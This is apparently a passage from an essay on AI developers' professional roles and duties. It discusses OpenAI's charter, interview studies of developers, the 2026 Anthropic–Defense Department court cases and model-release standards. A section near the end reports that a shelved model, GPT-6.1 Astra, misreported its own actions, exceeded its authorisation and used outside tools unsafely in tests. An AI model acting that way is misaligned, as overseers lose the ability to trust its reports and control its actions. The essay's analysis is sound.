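The engineer's role has the clearest rule about safety. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, tells its members in its code of ethics to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". But civil engineers often have the power to enforce their duty, because in many places a bridge can't go ahead until a licensed engineer has signed the plans. The engineer in the release case lacks that power, since the company can go ahead with the rest of the team if she refuses.

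A scientist's role includes a duty to share results, which is a better reason to publish the results than to release the model. Releasing the model would let other researchers test it more thoroughly, but they don't need it to learn about the three failures, and a copy that is open to every researcher is also open to people who want to misuse it.

The idea of quasi-public power resembles the reasoning in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), in which the US Supreme Court let Illinois limit what Chicago's grain warehouses charged. Farmers and merchants had little choice but to use the warehouses, and the court reasoned that owners who put their property to such a use had given the public an interest in it. An AI company can have similar power over people who never became its customers, such as the stranger whose files the model alters. The comparison is weaker for customers, who can wait six weeks and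 buy from the rival.

None of these roles would let the company hide the three failures from the ministry. They differ on whether it may release the model, and some don't cover release at all. A manufacturer may release the model with a warning, while a holder of quasi-public power has to wait for a review. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department concerns the supplier's role in practice.

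### OpenAI's mission as a source of duty

OpenAI is the best-known example of a company that chose to be a trustee. It wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must put someone else's interests before her own, as a trustee does when managing a child's inheritance. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

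In its charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A company that made the same promise would have to find out how careful its rival was, because it might have reason to help a careful rival instead of trying to release first. But OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any real effect, and an executive could cite that sentence in favour of release. Since the charter could be used to support either decision, a great deal depends on who interprets it.

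Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor of OpenAI, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had abandoned its mission for profit. In March 2025 a federal judge in California refused to block OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure while the case continued. A donor's lawsuit is a poor way to find out whether a company has served humanity, because the court can decide the case on what the founders promised the donor, or on whether he sued in time, without determining what the mission requires.

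The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, had a more direct influence. In October 2025 they allowed OpenAI to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit kept control and about a quarter of the shares. Under commitments the attorneys general obtained, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions, and a safety committee can halt a release.

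If the company in the release case had made these commitments, its directors could not count the profit lost to the rival in their decision. They could still argue that the mission needs a rich and influential company, which would let them consider profit again. The commitments' effect therefore depends on whether anyone can challenge that argument.

Humanity is not in a good position to enforce an AI developer's duty to it. A child whose trustee gambles away her inheritance can sue. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance the public purpose against profit, so everyone else has to rely on public officials. A mission also binds only the company that adopted it, so OpenAI's charter gives other AI developers no duties.

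### What medicine had and AI development lacked

By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Many of the principles resembled those of medical ethics, such as respecting autonomy and preventing harm. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that the resemblance was misleading because AI development lacked four features of medicine that helped doctors act on their principles.

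Medicine has a common aim, the health of the patient, and the law gives doctors fiduciary duties to pursue it. Mittelstadt pointed out that AI developers have nobody equivalent to a patient, and that companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders. This has changed only slightly. OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, which affects what their directors may consider but does not give engineers a client whose interests come first. *Machine learning for precision medicine*, a recent study of exercises in which developers imagine themselves as people their systems affect, still describes AI developers as typically lacking ethical frameworks based on fiduciary duties.

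The second feature was a long professional history that included failures. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, was mainly about professional conduct and doing patients good, and respect for patients' own choices came later. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study and other abuses in American research. AI developers had no comparable history. They also came from many disciplines, and might never learn how their decisions affected people. They have since acquired some shared habits, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release. These habits make it easier to recognise a careless company, but they don't establish what makes a good AI developer.

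Medicine also had tested methods for turning principles into practice, including ethics committees, accreditation and a large body of past cases. In AI, most methods for building values into a design had been tried only in universities. This has changed more since 2023, as the leading companies have published policies that link test results to particular safeguards, but it is unclear whether these methods work. The company in the release case has such a policy, and it permits release. *Machine learning for precision medicine* adds that medicine itself still has trouble putting principles into practice, which people who cite it as a model for AI often overlook.

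The last feature was accountability. A doctor can lose her licence or face a malpractice claim. Software engineers generally need no licence, and a professional association can do little more than expel a member, who can then keep working. Since Mittelstadt wrote, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and a California law of 2025 have required companies that build the most capable models to manage serious risks. The California law also protects employees who report certain dangers. But neither law requires individual engineers to hold a licence, so there is still no licensing board that can bar an engineer from the profession.

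Mittelstadt suggested licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He also suggested focusing less on unethical individuals and more on unethical companies and business models. Legislators have so far focused more on companies than on licensing developers, which has clarified companies' legal duties but done little to define the engineer's role.

### How developers describe their own work

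Developers might have a settled role even if the law doesn't recognise it, provided they broadly agree on what it is. Griffin and two colleagues, who later wrote *Excuses, excuses*, interviewed 40 AI developers in several world regions between February and October 2022. They found 30 through LinkedIn and 10 through referrals. The participants worked in fields including health care, finance and agriculture, and 22 had doctorates.

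The interviewers asked developers whether their occupation had an overall aim, as medicine has health. The answers included efficiency, the time users spend on a platform, and making money. The most common answer, from ten developers, was that the aim depends on the industry, so a developer would pursue health at a hospital and justice after moving to a law firm. Almost half of the participants thought the occupation was neither ethical nor unethical, often because it was too new for anyone to have considered the question.

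The developers interviewed were also divided about their authority. Seventeen said they could pause a project, or withdraw part of a system from use, to investigate possible harm. Thirteen said they could only raise the matter with a manager, and seven said they did not have the authority. Sixteen thought developers in their position should have the power to intervene, and 18 thought they should only be able to raise the matter. Developers would probably not split so evenly on this if their role were settled.

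Twenty-seven of the 40 participants had been unsure, at some time in the previous five years, how to act ethically with a data set or a model. Fifteen said that they had turned, or would turn, to trusted colleagues for help, 11 said the same of their managers, and nine had nowhere to go for help. Only one would have asked the people whom the system affected, and nobody would have consulted a code of ethics. This fits research that Mittelstadt cites, which found that codes had no discernible effect on behaviour unless organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

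The study is limited because the developers who took part had agreed to talk about ethics and may have been more interested in it than their colleagues. The interviews also ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so few participants are likely to have faced a decision like the one in the release case.

Working towards health did not give the developers interviewed for *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* (Nichol, Sankar and colleagues, 2023) a shared view of their own duties. If a developer's aim comes from the industry, people who build tools for health care should have one of the clearest roles. In 40 interviews with developers in the United States who build tools that predict patients' health, 70 per cent of participants said something that showed moral engagement. Most of these statements showed only awareness of a moral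 issue, and fewer showed that the speaker accepted responsibility or saw a way to act. The researchers also found eight ways in which participants played down possible harms or shifted responsibility for them. They explain that developers' views matter because regulation of these tools seemed to be moving towards heavy reliance on self-regulation, which works only if developers accept the responsibility.

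There is still little evidence from medicine. Fantus, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* that far less was known about how developers deal with ethical problems than about the views of clinicians, patients and health-system leaders.

Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia for *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, to find out who developers think is responsible. Seven came from universities, seven from government and seven from private companies. The interviewers left ethics undefined to learn what the participants meant by it. The participants accepted some responsibility but assigned much of it to others. They saw themselves as standing between powerful organisations that set the terms of a project, users who decide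 what to do with the product, and systems that develop in ways their makers can't control.

This fairly describes many developers' situation, and it would suit the engineer in the release case. But the chief executive could say much the same about investors, the ministry and the model. If everyone in the chain says they stand between other people who are responsible, nobody is left to make the decision. Orr and Davis conclude that responsibility for AI belongs to groups, which need guidance and oversight at every stage. That may be right, but a group can meet its responsibility only if some of its members have specific jobs.

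### Employees who objected

Protests are evidence of what some developers will do, beyond what they say about their role in interviews. Orr and Davis begin with a letter that 3,000 Google employees signed in April 2018, objecting to the company's work for the Pentagon on AI for drones. The letter was addressed to Google's chief executive, and the project ended. Orr and Davis call the case an anomaly because ethical decisions are rarely so simple and companies are rarely so responsive.

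Employees of AI companies have continued to object. In 2026 some signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the pace of AI development, and others resigned on grounds of conscience. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left in February as the company began to test advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained her reasons in The New York Times. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, left in March over the company's agreement with the Defense Department.

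A resignation can support opposite views of the role. An employee may resign because she thinks her job gives her no say in such decisions, so she has to leave before she can object. Or she may think that a good researcher should object, and that the company has made it impossible for her to do the job well. A letter from people who stay is better evidence that they see objecting as part of their work, because they sign as employees and expect to be heard for that reason. Such a letter would fit Collins's view that a role can include a duty to challenge the organisation. But it doesn't show what colleagues who didn't sign think, since they may have disagreed, or they may have agreed and been afraid for their jobs.

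### Ranking the roles, building a new one, or doing without

One response to an unsettled role is to accept that developers have several roles and to rank those roles. The space shuttle Challenger disaster shows why a ranking could matter. On the evening before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his recommendation, and the shuttle's seven crew members died the next day.

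If the company had ranked the engineer's role above the manager's on questions of safety, switching roles would have made no difference. The IEEE's word "paramount" expresses such a ranking. But the reason for the ranking is moral, because it rests on lives mattering more than a launch schedule. Burelli's theory can't supply the ranking, because it doesn't establish which of a company's several functions comes first. A ranking is less helpful when both sides appeal to safety. The ministry may say that soldiers will die without the model, while the engineer says that strangers will suffer if it fails.

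Another response is to create a new role, as Mittelstadt and Sharma propose. Under European medicines law, a manufacturer can't sell a batch of medicine until a "qualified person" has certified it, and that person is personally responsible for the certificate. A similar law for AI could require one named person in each company to certify a model before release, so a legislature wouldn't have to begin by licensing everyone who works on one. The head of safety would then have a defined duty and the power to carry it out, and the engineer would know whom to tell.

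A supporter of the justified-role view should want this, but it has two difficulties. First, a qualified person checks a batch of medicine against an agreed specification, and no comparable specification exists for the steps a model may take in a long task. Second, companies that expect to be bound by the rules have an interest in making them lenient. Medicine took more than a century to get from its first American code to the Belmont Report, and much of what the profession learned came from disasters.

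General morality has the advantage that people can apply it before AI developers have a settled role. On Douglas's and Applbaum's reasoning, a company can claim an exemption from the duty not to be reckless only if somebody else is able to restrain it. A company whose role is unsettled can't point to any such arrangement. The uncertainty therefore weakens a company's claim to special permission much more than it weakens a stranger's complaint that the company was careless.

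General moral principles are less good than role standards at dividing up the work. Everyone in the company has a duty not to help impose an unreasonable risk, but that doesn't determine who should repeat the test, who may delay the launch, or where the engineer should go if the head of safety ignores her. The nine developers in Griffin's study who had nowhere to take their concerns already had a conscience, but they lacked someone whose job was to respond.

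The three responses can work together. Until there is a settled role, the duty not to harm people recklessly limits what the company may do, and the chief executive can't escape it by choosing a more convenient role. The familiar roles add a duty to tell the ministry about all three failures, which is specific enough to act on now. A company can also create part of a new role without waiting for a legislature, by naming the person who must approve a release and giving that person the power to refuse.

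## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In 2026 a disagreement about what an AI company owes its government as a supplier reached two American courts. Anthropic let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for most purposes, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. The department wanted to use Claude for anything lawful, and when Anthropic refused, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Both sides claimed the right to act on their own view of a supplier's role.

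### How a contract term became a national security case

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With both bans in place, the department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

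That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans.

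Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. The next day his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They never closed the deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

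### Who decides how the military uses a model

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is an argument from democracy, because voters can't remove Amodei the way they can remove a president who misuses the military.

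Michael also worried that AI models are hard to inspect and that a supplier that disapproved of an operation might interfere with it. He was still making the case on CNBC on 20 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he asked, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" He also said Anthropic's terms banned weapons development and battlefield management, which goes well beyond the two bans in Lin's account of the negotiations.

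Amodei accepted much of this. In a public statement on 26 February, which Lin quotes, he agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he thought that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do", and that his company could not "in good conscience" allow them. He told Michael that the law on surveillance did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

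Both sides agreed that the government commands the armed forces, but they disagreed about whether a restriction on a product is a military decision. Suppose a firm leases trucks to an army on condition that they never carry explosives. The firm has not decided how the army fights, because the army can move its explosives in other trucks. But if the firm owns the only trucks that can cross the mountains, or if drivers have to phone it before each trip, the condition starts to work like a veto.

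Both features came up in the dispute. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line. Lin took this as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that the company had sought any other part in operations. Even so, an officer who needed an exception would have had to wait for Anthropic's answer. As for alternatives, Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors, which makes it hard to see how Anthropic could hold a veto. But Freedom Bunker relays a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, so it probably could not be replaced quickly.

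The democratic argument also falls short of Hegseth's conclusion. An elected government may decide what its army does, but that doesn't mean every company must help on whatever terms the government prefers. The department, not Congress, also made the demand for all lawful uses.

Anthropic's argument is uneven too. As the model's developer, it knows a good deal about whether the model is reliable enough to control a weapon, but it has no special authority on whether surveillance law is out of date, which is a question of public policy. If a government shouldn't be the only judge of how closely it may watch its citizens, that is a better argument for giving the decision to Congress or the courts than to a vendor.

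### The California rulings

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended the government's measures while the case continued. According to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026), she found no support in the statute for the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary in this way. She also found, in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, that Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond, and that the department had ignored procedures Congress required, including considering less intrusive measures. The injunction left the department free to stop buying Claude.

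On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, ruling without a trial because nobody disputed the relevant facts. The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. She read this as covering secret attacks rather than open disagreement over a contract.

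By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model. It now argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. But the department tests each new model and decides when to install it, and Lin found nothing to suggest that the company would attempt sabotage. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in that the department no longer trusted it.

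Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had complained of the company's "arrogance", and Michael, in his memorandum justifying the designation, had objected to the company's dealings with the press. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without criticizing it publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the department had worked under the two bans for years without calling them a security risk. She also found that the government had denied the company due process. The department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

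Lin distinguished the government's power as a customer from its power as a sovereign. Courts give officials more latitude in ending contracts, much as they do in managing government employees. Barring a company from every agency and telling private firms to shun it goes far beyond ending a contract. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

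### The appeals court's ruling and the dissent

Anthropic challenged the other designation directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to suspend it. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtains vital AI technology during a war.

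On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The law in this case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly. It covers the possibility that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that no bad motive was necessary. In its later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic described the majority's test as depending on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

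The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, the majority pointed to two incidents. In one, Claude turned down questions from researchers at a government agency, and in the other, Anthropic told officials that an operation they were considering would breach its terms. If a model refused to cooperate during an operation, people could die. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government no longer claimed Anthropic could control Claude after deployment, but the majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

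Lin had described what seem to be the same incidents differently. In that account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude, but Amodei then assured the department that the company had no objection. A court will find little in either story if it looks for signs of sabotage, but more if it asks whether a cautious official could worry about refusals.

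The two courts can both be right about the statutes, because the majority did not dispute that § 3252 requires a bad motive. But they disagree about the government's motive. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found that the designation followed from the refused contract term and was unrelated to Anthropic's public advocacy. It also treated the department's failure to give the notice required by the 2018 Act as harmless error.

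Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she thought the 2018 Act requires the same malicious intent as § 3252, so the department had no authority to use it against Anthropic. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed which threats it had in mind. The word "manipulate" doesn't always imply malice, as when a physiotherapist manipulates a joint, but it sounds more sinister in a list that starts with sabotage.

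On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports the administration's view that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided. Lin's ruling still blocks the § 3252 designation, but the designation under the 2018 Act keeps Anthropic out of defence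 contracts.

Neither court decided how a good AI supplier should behave. Lin did not hold that Anthropic was right about autonomous weapons, and the majority did not hold that the company had behaved badly. Still, the majority's reading gives the department considerable power to define the role in practice. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could use the 2018 Act against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Most companies would rather change their terms than lose every customer that uses their products in defence work.

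### Whether a supplier may refuse to sell

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that a company may turn down government work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He objects to a vendor supplying a critical system while keeping control over its lawful uses. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was the exception, because using the Act would have made refusal impossible.

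On the functional view, a refusal matters if it weakens the state's ability to make decisions and carry them out. A refusal has little effect on that ability while other vendors can do the work. If only one company could supply something the country needed to survive a war, a supporter of this view would probably favour compelling it to do so. Supporters could disagree about how near the danger has to be and what the state owes the people it compels. Someone who follows Burelli might accept the state's need for the model as sufficient justification, while someone who accepts Williams's basic legitimation demand would want the state to justify the order to the company's staff as well.

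On the general-morality view, a company may refuse to take part in what it reasonably believes is wrong, and must refuse to help impose reckless harm. Lin cites a news report that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Supporters of the general-morality view disagree about whether the prospect of being replaced should affect a company's decision. Those who judge by results might think Anthropic should have stayed if its replacement would be less careful, while those who think people have a special responsibility for their own acts would say Anthropic must not supply a weapon it believed unreliable, even if another company would.

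On the justified-role view, the answer depends on which rule for suppliers would be best. Most firms may choose their customers, but the law has long required innkeepers and railways to serve everyone, because travellers often had no alternative. People will want to restrict AI developers' right to refuse if they think the leading models resemble a railway, but not if they see several companies competing for the same contract.

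### Whether it may build limits into what it sells

A limit can be a clause in a contract, a refusal that the developer trains into the model, or a means of switching the model off from outside. The buyer can read a clause and decline to sign, but a trained refusal takes effect during use, when there is no time to negotiate. Lin found that the bans on certain uses of Claude Gov were contractual, since Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used the model. Lin's reasoning was mostly about the clauses and the appeals court's was mostly about the training. This helps explain why Anthropic looks like a stubborn negotiator in Lin's ruling and an operational hazard in the appeals court's.

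An army needs tools that behave predictably, so the functional view counts against unpredictable refusals. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas raised this problem at the hearing in May, saying that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". But a weapon that picks the wrong targets is also a bad tool, and a general who cared only about winning might welcome a ban on using it. Surveillance divides supporters of the functional view more sharply. Those who measure a government by its effectiveness may see a ban on it as an obstacle. Those who follow Williams may think that a state that watches all its citizens will find it harder to justify its power to them, though they would still have to explain why a vendor should be the one to stop it.

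General moral principles permit a developer to set limits that it discloses, and sometimes require it to. A manufacturer who knows that a crane fails above ten tonnes, for example, shouldn't sell it to lift twelve. The same principles rule out hidden limits, which deceive the buyer and could get people killed. People who apply these principles can still disagree about disclosed limits, because the soldiers whom a refusal endangers have moral claims too. They will approve of the ban on using Claude in autonomous weapons if they think it would make serious mistakes there, but may not if they think a human crew would make more.

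On the justified-role view, the two bans require different defenses. In Russell's filtering model, a role admits some reasons and excludes others. A supplier's role might admit the supplier's evidence about reliability but exclude its opinions about public policy. The ban on autonomous weapons would then pass easily, as would Amodei's warning that Claude might collect more than its user intended, but his claim that surveillance law is out of date might not. Some supporters of the view would accept that result and leave the law to Congress. Others would reply that nobody could justify a role that required a supplier to help with mass surveillance until the law was updated.

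### Whether the state may penalise a refusal

The government could have stopped buying Claude, as any dissatisfied customer may. It went further and excluded Anthropic from other companies' defence contracts, then from work for every federal agency, and finally, in Hegseth's announcement, from any business with military contractors. Under Trump's order, even the Federal Housing Finance Agency stopped using Claude. Anthropic estimated in Lin's court that all the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

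The functional view can support excluding Claude from weapons systems if the department reasonably fears that it will fail there. It is harder to see what the army gains when a housing agency changes its software. Two supporters of the view could apply the same standard and still disagree about the facts. A tough-minded one might say that punishing one vendor publicly keeps the others compliant, while another might answer that frightened suppliers give worse advice. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people who work in AI argued that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. An army that hears less about those risks is likely to buy worse weapons.

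On the general-morality view, officials are bound by the same principles as companies. They need a strong reason to punish people for refusing to do what they sincerely and reasonably think is wrong, and a stronger one to punish them for saying so. The officials' motive therefore matters, even if the supplier's motive is irrelevant under the 2018 Act. Anyone persuaded by Lin's finding of retaliation will condemn what the government did, while anyone persuaded by the appeals court will think the government was protecting itself as a customer, though perhaps more harshly than it needed to. Supporters of this view may also disagree about when losing business becomes a punishment, since nobody has a right to a defence contract but Anthropic lost the chance to compete for one.

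The justified-role view applies to Hegseth's role as well as to Anthropic's. Under Rawls's method, we ask what a legislator would think of a general rule that lets a defence secretary exclude any supplier whose restrictions he reasonably considers dangerous, whatever the supplier's motives. The rule has some merit, because motives are hard to prove and a mistake can cost lives. But the legislator would also have to consider that a secretary might use the power to silence critics. She might grant it on condition that the supplier first receives notice and a chance to reply, and Congress wrote such a condition into the 2018 Act. Supporters of the view who trust officials may think the secretary can sometimes skip this step, as the majority allowed. Those who think the power is acceptable only with the condition will say that Hegseth stepped outside his role when he ignored it, even if the full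 court finds that he acted within the law.

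## What functional standards settle about releasing a model

A standard for releasing an AI model has three parts: what the company tests, who decides on the results, and how much risk is acceptable. Functional standards help mainly with the first part, much as they do for a new bridge. A bridge's function explains why engineers test it with lorries. It is less help in choosing the official who approves the bridge, and it doesn't determine how small the chance of collapse has to be.

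### Two decisions about Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. Given the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber capabilities.

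OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it on 28 September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. The fault resembles the one in the release case, but OpenAI held this model back.

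A functional standard helps a company find faults like those of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did parts of its job badly. People who hand a task to an assistant want it to finish the task, respect their limits and report honestly, so a company that knows what its model is for also knows to test these things. The standard is less helpful with GPT-6 Astra, which was worrying because it did one job so well. A model that breaks into a hospital's network at its user's request has done what the user wanted, so a company has a reason to test for that ability only if it thinks about the hospital.

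A supporter of the functional view could reply that a developer's function, unlike its model's, is to supply useful tools, and that a tool for attacking hospitals isn't useful. But such a tool is very useful to the attacker, so the reply works only if "useful" means useful for acceptable purposes. The description of the developer's function then already contains a moral judgement.

Even where the function supplies the tests, it may not show how to weigh the results. Jain said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task becomes hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model finishes 80 of 100 tasks and exceeds its authorisation in 1, while a new one finishes 92 and exceeds it in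 3. A firm sorting old invoices might prefer the new model, and a hospital might prefer the old one. Both want an assistant that does its job well, but they stand to lose different things when it oversteps.

Somebody also has to define overstepping. If a user asks a model to tidy a folder and it also deletes duplicate files in a neighbouring one, one tester may call that a failure and another sensible initiative. On 29 October OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version gives clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals, and explains that being faithful to what people intend doesn't mean obeying them to the letter. That is a reasonable account of an assistant's purpose, but it leaves room for judgement. A company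 that both writes the definition and counts the failures could reduce its count from three to one without changing the model.

Most of what the public knows about both decisions comes from OpenAI's own tests. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out that *The Wall Street Journal*'s original report did not name the two safety evaluations in which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor. Still, OpenAI gave up a launch just before its annual developer conference, and it had little reason to invent a fault. But it wanted to sell GPT-6 Astra, which gave it an obvious reason to think well of that model's safeguards. The evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra was faulty is therefore better than the evidence that the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra are sufficient.

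### Thirty thousand failures a day

If customers give the model in the release case a million tasks a day, and it fails as often as it did in testing, it will exceed its authorisation 30,000 times a day. The confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.5 per cent gives a range of about 6,000 to 85,000. If the company gives the model only to the ministry, for a trial of 200 tasks a day, it should expect about six failures a day.

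On average, scale makes no difference to whether a model's benefits exceed the damage it causes, because the benefits grow along with the failures. Suppose an average task is worth $5 to the customer. At a failure rate of 3 per cent, the benefits exceed the damage as long as an average failure costs less than about $167, whether the model does 200 tasks or a million. If the true rate is 8.5 per cent, that limit falls to about $59, and if it is 0.6 per cent, it rises to about $830. But the calculation needs a figure for the cost of an average failure, and knowing that the model exists to carry out long tasks doesn't provide one. It also sets the customer's $5 against losses that may fall on strangers.

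Scale affects whether a company can repair all of a model's failures. If each failure takes ten minutes to check and repair, six take an hour, which one employee can fit into a morning. Thirty thousand take 5,000 hours, or a day's work for 625 people. A company could therefore honestly promise the ministry that it will repair every failure, but be unable to promise the public the same.

Rare disasters also become frequent when a model does more tasks. Suppose one failure in a million is catastrophic, perhaps because the model shuts down a power station. In the ministry's trial, the company would expect to wait more than 450 years for one. At a million tasks a day, it would expect one about every 33 days. The 100 test tasks give almost no information about failures this rare. Even a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks has a 99 per cent chance of being missed by 100 tests, and it would occur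 about 100 times daily at a million tasks a day.

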